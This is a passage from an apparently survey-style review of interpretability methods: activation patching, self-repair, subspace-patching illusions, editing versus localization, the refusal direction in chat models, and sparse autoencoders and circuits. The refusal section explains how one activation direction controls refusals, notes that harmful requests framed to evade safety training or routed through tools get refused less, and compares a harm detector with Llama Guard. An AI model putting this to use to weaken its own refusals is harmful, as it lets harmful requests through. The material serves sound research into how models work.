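Each figure is the share of combinations of model and task that reached that level. Reaching it is a stricter standard than most CAA studies use, where a vector counts as effective if it shifts the answers at all. The results show that success on a few models is poor evidence for a claim about language models in general, but because the standards differ, they don't show that CAA is less general than the studies above suggest. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, attention designs and other architectural features, and found no pattern that explained where the methods failed.

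## Swapping activations to find where an answer is decided

Activation patching uses only activations that the model computes itself, whereas steering adds a vector that the model might never compute. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. They repeat this at different layers and tokens to look for the places that hold the information that decides between two answers.

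### The recovery score

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the altered prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved clean one and let the later layers continue from there.
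4. In all three runs, subtract the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris".

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the swap closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{clean} - \text{altered}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run, the score is $(2 - (-1)) / (3 - (-1)) = 0.75$. A score of 0 means the swap didn't change the logit difference, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards "Rome". Scores from different places don't have to add up to 1, because several layers in a row can carry the same information.

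The score depends on the measure used. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" in the three runs would be 95%, 27% and 88%, and the same swap would score about 0.9. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses logits because they vary more smoothly than probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely.

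The altered prompt determines what a swap can find. Both prompts above ask for a city, so an activation that encodes only "the answer is a city" is nearly the same in both runs and will score about 0, even if the model can't answer without it. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" instead of naming another building. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends substituting ordinary words, because noise makes the input less like normal text. Replacing an activation with zeros has the same drawback, as *reward-lens* (2026) points out.

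Researchers can copy activations in either direction. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into the altered run shows what restores a behaviour, and copying altered activations into the clean run shows what breaks it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply "Paris" on its own. Copying one clean head into the altered run restores the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run does nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

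### Do the Llama 2 models store language and concept separately?

The logit lens showed English words in the middle layers of Llama 2 even when the model was writing Chinese, but it couldn't show whether those layers represent an English word or a concept in no particular language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) investigated this question in *Separating Tongue from Thought* using activation patching, mainly on the Llama 2 7B base model.

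Their prompts gave five worked examples of translating single words, then a sixth word with its translation missing. One prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German to Italian, and another for "lemon" from French to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the "book" prompt into the same position of the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. These were the typical answers over 200 pairs of prompts, with layers numbered from 0:

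| Layer of the swap | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

A swap in the early layers does not change the answer. From layer 12 it changes the answer's language, and a few layers later it changes the concept too. So the last token seems to receive the output language first and then the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite order. The middle stage, where a swap changes only the language, was also less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

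Two hypotheses fit these results. Under the first, the model represents the concept separately from its language, and the last layers turn it into a word of the output language. Under the second, the concept is always tied to the input language, so the model represents something like "German book" and has to translate from German in particular. With ten languages, the model would need ten ways of producing a word under the first hypothesis, one for each output language, and 90 under the second, one for each ordered pair of different languages.

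Both hypotheses predict that replacing the activations at the word "lemon" with those at the word "book" will make the model output the Chinese word for "book". This worked when the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier and continued through all later layers.

To tell the hypotheses apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for the same concept from five prompts with different input and output languages. If the activation is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

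$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} (z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Under the first hypothesis, averaging leaves the concept intact, so the model should still be able to translate it. Under the second, the average mixes "German book", "Dutch book" and so on, so translation should get worse. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different worked examples within a single language pair did not raise it, so the gain seems to come from combining languages. The pattern was the same in Llama 2 70B and four other models.

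One flaw in this test is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so one of the averaged activations came from the word the model had to produce. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers inserted averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition. Llama 2 7B defined the concept about as well as when it saw the word itself, or slightly better. For the English definitions, none of the averaged activations came from English prompts.

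The result is good evidence against a fully separate representation for each input language. It doesn't rule out partial mixing of concept and language, because averaging would also shrink whatever is specific to one language. The result is also consistent with the model converting every input word into an internal English word, since the five activations would then share that word and the average would still work. Dumas and colleagues didn't test the chat models. They tested only simple concepts, and leave open what happens with words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

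### Backup behaviour

Removing a component can have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another's effect on the answer increased, which partly made up for the loss. This makes it unclear whether the first layer or its replacement is responsible for the answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when the output of a single attention head is replaced. They tested several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and the original Llama 7B. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the fall in the logit with the direct effect they had removed. If a head's direct effect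 is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the logit. Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of repair, neither of which requires a dedicated backup component.

The first is the rescaling of the final vector. Removing a head usually makes this vector shorter, so the model scales up everything that remains. If removing a head lowers a logit from 10 to 9.5 and the scale rises by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, recovering almost 0.2 of the missing 0.5. They roughly estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

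The second is that some later neurons partly cancel the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. When one head in Llama 7B was removed, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of the lost direct effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancelling explains repair much more generally. They studied how chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference in logits between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value ($\lambda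 = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If a backup switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. If a component always pushes against the main neurons, its contribution should follow a straight line with a negative slope. With $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, for example, it contributes −1 in normal use, 1 at the midpoint and 3 after full reversal. A researcher who compared only the normal run with one altered run would see the component switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might mistake it for a backup.

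Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at two intermediate settings quite well, though other smooth curves might have too. This is convincing evidence that many apparent backups are already active before anything fails. Whether the account covers repair in general is less clear, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose components whose output vectors favoured or suppressed words related to truth.

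Rushing and Nanda think backup behaviour is less of a problem when researchers only want to know which components matter at all, because a few components matter far more than the rest and repair is usually partial. Borderline components could still be misclassified.

### Patching along a chosen direction

A researcher who suspects that a direction $v$ carries a concept can swap only that part of the activation. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

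$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{altered}} + \big((h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{altered}})\cdot v\big)\, v$$

Swapping only a subspace of an activation is more precise than swapping the whole activation, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can create an effect that a full swap wouldn't have.

Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the clean and altered prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but is 0 on both prompts. Take $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies halfway between the two axes:

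| Activation | Ignored number | Idle number |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Altered | −1 | 0 |
| Altered, after swapping everything | 1 | 0 |
| Altered, after swapping along $v$ | 0 | 1 |

The clean and altered activations differ by (2, 0). The part of that difference along $v$ is (1, 1), and adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The swap has set the idle number to 1, a value that neither prompt produces, because of a difference that the model ignores. The answer may now change as the researcher hoped, even though the model used neither number to choose between the two answers.

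Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model is told that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed some milk to someone, and it has to name that person. It uses the order of the names to reach the correct answer, "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward step so that swapping activations along it would make the model choose the wrong name, then did the same in the residual stream. They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

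| What they swapped | Feed-forward step | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward step, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole activation slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. The feed-forward step has many such dimensions because it compresses 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on its output. After replacing the step's weights with random numbers, the researchers could still find a direction that worked. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which later layers cannot bypass.

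Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how networks spread information over many units, and argue that the test of removing the ignored part would rule out good directions too. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, whose three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so it copies its input. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. With an input of 1, swapping in the third unit from a run with an input of 5 changes the output to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the ignored part of this direction, the swap changes the output only to 1.8.

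This calculation doesn't support their objection. The remaining part of the direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than 1, and they use it without rescaling. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code did, brings the output back to 5, though they say it would make the discrepancy larger. The good direction therefore passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because only one combination of the three units affects the output and both directions reduce to it. We can't learn from the toy network whether the test works in a real model.

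Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the feed-forward step changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the difference. But the usual difference here was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 47% fall would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1. In a second experiment, on facts in GPT2-XL, the original study trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so those directions may not work on any other pair.

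When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, their trained direction produced the intended behavior 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the feed-forward step. The two groups therefore largely agree on where to look. A researcher can also swap the whole activation as a check. If that has no effect but swapping only the chosen direction has a large one, the activation may contain two effects that normally cancel out, or swapping the direction may have activated a pathway that is normally inactive.

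### Why a successful edit doesn't show where something is stored

Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model at that location. If changing one layer makes the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, that does not by itself show that the layer stored the tower's location.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the clean feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers and measures how far the right answer's probability recovers. Separately, they used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

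Tracing scores barely predicted edit success, although edits should work best at layers with high scores if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. Results on GPT2-XL were similar.

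ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Success varied more in those tests, but tracing scores still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The link was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses.

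Tracing may still be right despite these results. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism. In GPT2-XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by changing activations along a single direction, and the imitation stopped working when they removed the part of that direction that the model doesn't use. An edit can thus create a new route to the false answer without changing where the true one was stored.

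Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned version of the original Llama 7B. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and steers the 16 whose probes are most accurate. With that method's simple steering vectors, steering those 16 heads was clearly better than steering random sets of 16 at making answers both truthful and informative. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

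However, the steering vectors and the choice of heads came from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe would probably also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as edits that could use every head. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the edit that could use every head, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

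Each single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer, so the edit is not entirely local. Training can also teach the model something new instead of using what a head already does. The experiment therefore shows that a successful edit is poor evidence of where truthfulness is located, but it does not rule out a particular location. Editing the heads with accurate probes still raised multiple-choice scores slightly more than editing other heads, so those heads may have a special connection to how the model ranks fixed answers.

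How much this matters depends on how the location will be used. Steering only requires that an edit there works. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require evidence that the model can't become untruthful without a detectable change in those heads. The same caution applies to Llama 2 7B Chat, where Kim and colleagues changed the political slant of essays by steering attention heads with directions from their probes. This shows that those heads can influence slant, but other heads might have worked just as well.

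## What the refusal direction represents

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request in 13 open chat models, including Llama 2 Chat. Several groups have since tested what this direction represents, and their results have changed the explanation more than once.

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. These requests differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the comparison can't confirm the simplest explanation, that the direction represents harm and the model refuses because it classifies the request as harmful. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how harmful the request is and one for how strongly the model tends to refuse. Refused harmful requests are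 at (1, 1) and answered harmless ones at (0, 0), so their difference, (1, 1), mixes harm with refusal. Separating the two requires the model's mistakes, both harmful requests that it answered, at (1, 0), and harmless requests that it refused, at (0, 1).

### Comparing two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to study chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which in Llama 2 belongs to the closing instruction tag. The model has the whole request available at both. For each position, they checked whether a mistake was closer to the refused harmful requests or to the answered harmless ones:

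| Mistake | Closer at the last token of the request to | Closer at the last token of the template to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the request group by how harmful the request is, while those at the end of the chat template group by whether the model goes on to refuse. They also tested neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were both grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

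This suggests that the model first represents whether the request is harmful and then, while processing the template, determines whether to refuse. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later activation could also represent harmfulness, sometimes incorrectly. If the model represented a harmful request as harmless at that point, it would answer, so its activations would still group by whether it refused.

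They next computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at the last token of the request. They took the refusal direction from the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, but adding either one made all three models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish them. A model might refuse to give a cake recipe because it now represents baking as dangerous, or because the added vector makes refusals more likely whatever the request.

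### A question with opposite answers

To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues needed a case where judging a request harmful and producing a refusal would lead to different answers. They told the model what the user wanted, such as to make a cake, and asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The two explanations make these predictions about adding a direction:

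| If the added direction represents... | Harmless request, normally "No" | Harmful request, normally "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| a judgement of harm | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |
| a tendency to refuse | "No" | "No" |

For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The harmful case is more informative, because the unchanged "No" could just mean that the refusal direction has no effect on this kind of question. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which is the opposite of how a judgement of harm would move the answer.

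These results show that the refusal direction is not a later, less accurate judgement of harm, because adding it should then have produced "Certainly". The harmfulness direction is also not just a second trigger for refusals, because adding it should then have left "No" in place. Nor does adding it simply make the model agree with everything, since it makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests.

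The test shows less clearly what the refusal direction does represent. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objects that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers replies that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing words associated with refusal. If so, it may represent something closer to negative wording than to a decision not to help.

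The direction is at least not tied to particular English words, because Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusal directions from one language also work in others. Another useful check would be to repeat the question test with neutral answers, such as X for harmful and Y for harmless. If the refusal direction no longer affected the answer, its effect in the original test probably came from the word "No".

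The harmfulness direction may partly track superficial cues such as alarming words. A forum post on another family of models, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, raises the same risk. The question test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that only tracked alarming words would change what the model says about a cake.

If harm and refusal are separate, a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues report this for some prompts written to get around safety training. Their evidence includes a detector that classifies a request by whether its activations at the last token of the request group with those of harmful or harmless requests. On one class of such prompts, the detector was 75% accurate with Qwen 2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect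 unsafe content.

### Does the separation hold in newer models?

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the question test on two newer chat models. Adding a harm direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in a stricter version of the test, which matched the size of the added vectors and included random directions for comparison, the harm direction changed none of Llama's answers and pushed the model slightly towards calling requests safe. The study's causal evidence for a separate harm direction therefore comes only from Qwen.

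The low cosine similarity in Llama 2 is weaker evidence than the question test that the model represents harm and refusal separately, because the two directions came from different tokens. A model could represent the same concept along different directions at different tokens. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at a later token, but 0.977 when both came from the end of the request. The 0.977 isn't good evidence that harm and refusal are the same concept either, since both directions came from largely the same comparison of requests. Similarity also depends on the layer, and according to *HARC* (2026), the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

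In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful tasks in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the models could use software tools. All eight refused less often with tools, although probes could still detect harmfulness in their activations. With tools, the harm signal had to be considerably stronger before a model refused. These results, which don't depend on comparing angles, support the idea that representing harm and turning it into a refusal are separate steps, and that the second can change while the first stays largely intact.

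Measurements on Gemma 2 9B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicate the second step. In the two-number example, refusing changes only the second number. The difference between refused and answered requests should therefore be (0, 1) for both harmful and harmless requests, making the two difference vectors parallel. In Gemma, just before the reply, their cosine similarity was only about 0.24 to 0.28. Noise can't explain most of this gap, because repeated estimates of each vector agreed much more closely, at 0.86 for harmful requests and 0.77 for harmless ones.

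The usual direction, computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, was also nearly perpendicular to the direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests (0.10). *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that mistaken refusals lie among the answered requests along the usual direction. Both results conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that mistaken refusals were closer to the refused harmful requests at the end of the template. The model and the choice of requests may both contribute to this conflict. Harmless requests that a model refuses often sound alarming, and harmful ones that it answers are probably less blatant, so even these comparisons don't isolate the decision to refuse.

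The causes of refusal may also differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests along chosen directions only, and measured what share of the effect of a full swap on refusal remained. Some swaps used a single harm direction, and others used a larger set of directions computed from moral stories, fables and ethical examples. For the larger set, Reblitz-Richardson also measured the effect on the model's moral judgements.

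| Model | Harm direction, effect on refusal | Moral directions, effect on refusal | Moral directions, effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In OLMo, the moral directions carried much of the information the model used to judge right and wrong, but they affected refusal no more than the harm direction did. In Llama, they affected refusal about as much as judgement. This suggests that OLMo refuses mainly in response to harm, and Llama in response to moral content more broadly. The contrast between the models is tentative because the OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests and the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement includes zero.

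The moral directions and the refusal direction seem to have different origins in OLMo, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The moral directions had formed by the end of the base model's training, and chat training then rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction in the chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction for the same comparison in the base model. That is about twice what a matched random comparison would give, so the base model had at most a weak version of the refusal direction. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already refused some requests, which suggests that the direction isn't always this weak before chat training.

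### Eleven kinds of refusal

A chat model may decline because a request is dangerous, because the model lacks an ability, or because the question makes no sense. Earlier work on the refusal direction concentrated on dangerous requests. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal in chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four covered incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks the model can't perform, and requests that treat it as a person. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 requests the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

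In Gemma, the refusal directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 between crime and hate speech, but only 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests. Directions computed from different requests in the same category usually had a similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for unclear or impossible requests.

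This partly agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who found refusal directions fairly consistent across types of harm. But they tested a narrower range of requests, and a direction that looks universal among dangerous requests may not be the one involved when a model says it can't see an attached picture.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model responded to 200 prompts, half of which it should refuse. They had chosen the prompts so that the model refused half of each group without steering. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. They conclude that the directions all act like a single control that makes refusals more or less frequent.

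However, these results are so close to 100% that they could hide real differences. At medium strength, false refusals ranged from 38% with several of the directions for unclear or impossible requests to 82% with the direction for professional advice. The weakest steering gave false refusal rates of 20 to 29%, well below the stated 50% without steering, so the lower-strength results may not come from the same test. Qwen was also an exception, because with the direction for incomplete requests it refused 50% of the prompts it should refuse and 47% of the others, almost the same as without steering.

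The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Joad and colleagues steered replies to 25 harmful prompts with each direction, then had a language model sort the replies by the reason they gave. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led it to cite its own limitations every time. The direction for incomplete requests usually led it to say that the request was unclear. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, for example, it replied, "I can't understand what you're saying". Most of the safety directions led it to cite harm or ethics.

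The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama 3, safety was the most common reason for nine of the 11 directions, including the one for requests that treat the model as a person. A harmful prompt already gives the model a reason to mention safety, which may outweigh the added direction's effect.

### How one control can hide several representations

The different directions and the similar refusal rates are compatible. Suppose an activation has three numbers: a general tendency to refuse, a tendency to cite safety, and a tendency to cite the model's limitations. A safety direction might be (1, 1, 0) and a limitations direction (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is

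$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

which is typical of the values in Gemma. Adding either one raises the first number by 1. If the model refuses whenever that number passes a threshold, both directions will produce exactly the same refusals, and only the wording will differ. A researcher who counted refusals would see one control and might conclude that the model has one representation of refusal.

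Even perpendicular directions can share a component in this way. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding either raises the first number by 1. A direction with a smaller shared component would have to be added at greater strength to have the same effect, which could explain why Gemma's false refusals rose more slowly with some directions than with others.

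Joad and colleagues also found evidence of this structure with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned features. The categories shared a core of features, and each had some specialised ones. The shared core could still be a mixture of several things. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for regions of directions that control refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions, in which up to five perpendicular directions, and any mixture of them with positive weights, controlled refusal. A direction that works well is therefore not necessarily the only one.

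The direction may still control refusal, as originally found, but "the model judged the request harmful" doesn't adequately explain what it represents. In Llama 2 Chat, it is better described as a tendency to refuse, which a separate representation of harm can trigger. In newer models, this tendency seems to have several forms. The reason a model gives for refusing is also unreliable evidence of the cause, since adding different directions could make Gemma attribute its refusal of the same request to danger, its own limitations or a failure to understand.

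## Sparse features, neurons and circuits

To find a direction for refusal or sycophancy, a researcher has to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher then works out what each one represents. Joad and colleagues used this tool to find the features that different kinds of refusal share. Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons, the obvious parts of a model to study, seemed impossible to interpret one at a time, a view that several studies from 2026 dispute.

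### Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

A neuron is a hidden unit between the two matrices of a feed-forward step. It adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

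The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the model uses three directions: (1, 0) for formality, (−0.6, 0.8) for law and (−0.6, −0.8) for cooking. The first number changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them, so neither number represents a single concept. If only one concept is present, the activation's dot product with that concept's direction is positive and its dot products with the other two are negative, so later layers can still use the dot products to separate the concepts. This becomes unreliable when many concepts are present at once.

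### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the matching directions $f_i$ to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i f_i + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the loss for one common type:

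$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. Other types penalise the total size of the features or keep only the largest few.

With the three directions above, a simple encoder could take the dot product of the activation with each direction and set negative results to zero. The activation (−1.2, 1.6) is the law direction at strength 2. Its dot products are −1.2, 2 and −0.56, so $z = (0, 2, 0)$ and the reconstruction is perfect. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1. The activation (0.4, 0.8) contains formality and law at strength 1 each. The encoder gives $z = (0.4, 0.4, 0)$, which reconstructs only (0.16, 0.32). The autoencoder finds the right features but makes both too weak, because their directions partly cancel. The squared error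 is 0.288 and the loss is 0.488. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors across very many activations, but some error always remains.

The features start without labels, so a language model usually writes one for each feature after seeing texts on which it is active. Natural language autoencoders avoid this step by producing a description directly. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) attribute some of the poor results with sparse autoencoders to a high error rate in this labelling.

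In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list further problems with sparse features. The reconstruction error is left uninterpreted, though the model may be using it. A broad feature can split into several narrow ones. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases a broad one should cover, so that the broad feature stays at zero on texts that fit its label.

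### From features to circuits

A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. The units can be autoencoder features or neurons. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for grammar in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Their method works as follows:

1. Subtract the logit for "is" from the logit for "are".
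2. Replace each non-linear step with a linear approximation that gives the same output on this prompt, for example by holding the attention weights fixed.
3. Score each unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the slope of the logit difference.
4. Keep the units with the highest scores.
5. Run the original model with every other unit set to its average activation, and check whether it still prefers "are".

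The scoring method, RelP, is related to layer-wise relevance propagation. Both split credit equally between two numbers that are multiplied together.

The same approximations give the strength of a connection between two units. If unit A has activation $a_A$ and writes along $d_A$, and unit B reads along $e_B$, then A contributes $a_A\,(d_A \cdot e_B)$ to B directly, leaving aside normalisation. Following the strongest connections back from the output gives a path to the input. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the path might run from "Dallas" through units for Texas to "Austin". Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that map a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the capital the model named.

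Many circuit studies use transcoders instead of ordinary autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts a feed-forward step's output from the step's input, so the transcoder's features can replace the step's computation. The blog post *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) also replaces GPT-2's attention steps, using separate transcoders for queries, keys and values.

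Two scores measure a circuit's quality. Let $m(M)$ be the logit difference in the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with every unit at its average, $m(C)$ the difference with only the circuit left intact, and $m(\bar{C})$ the difference with only the rest left intact:

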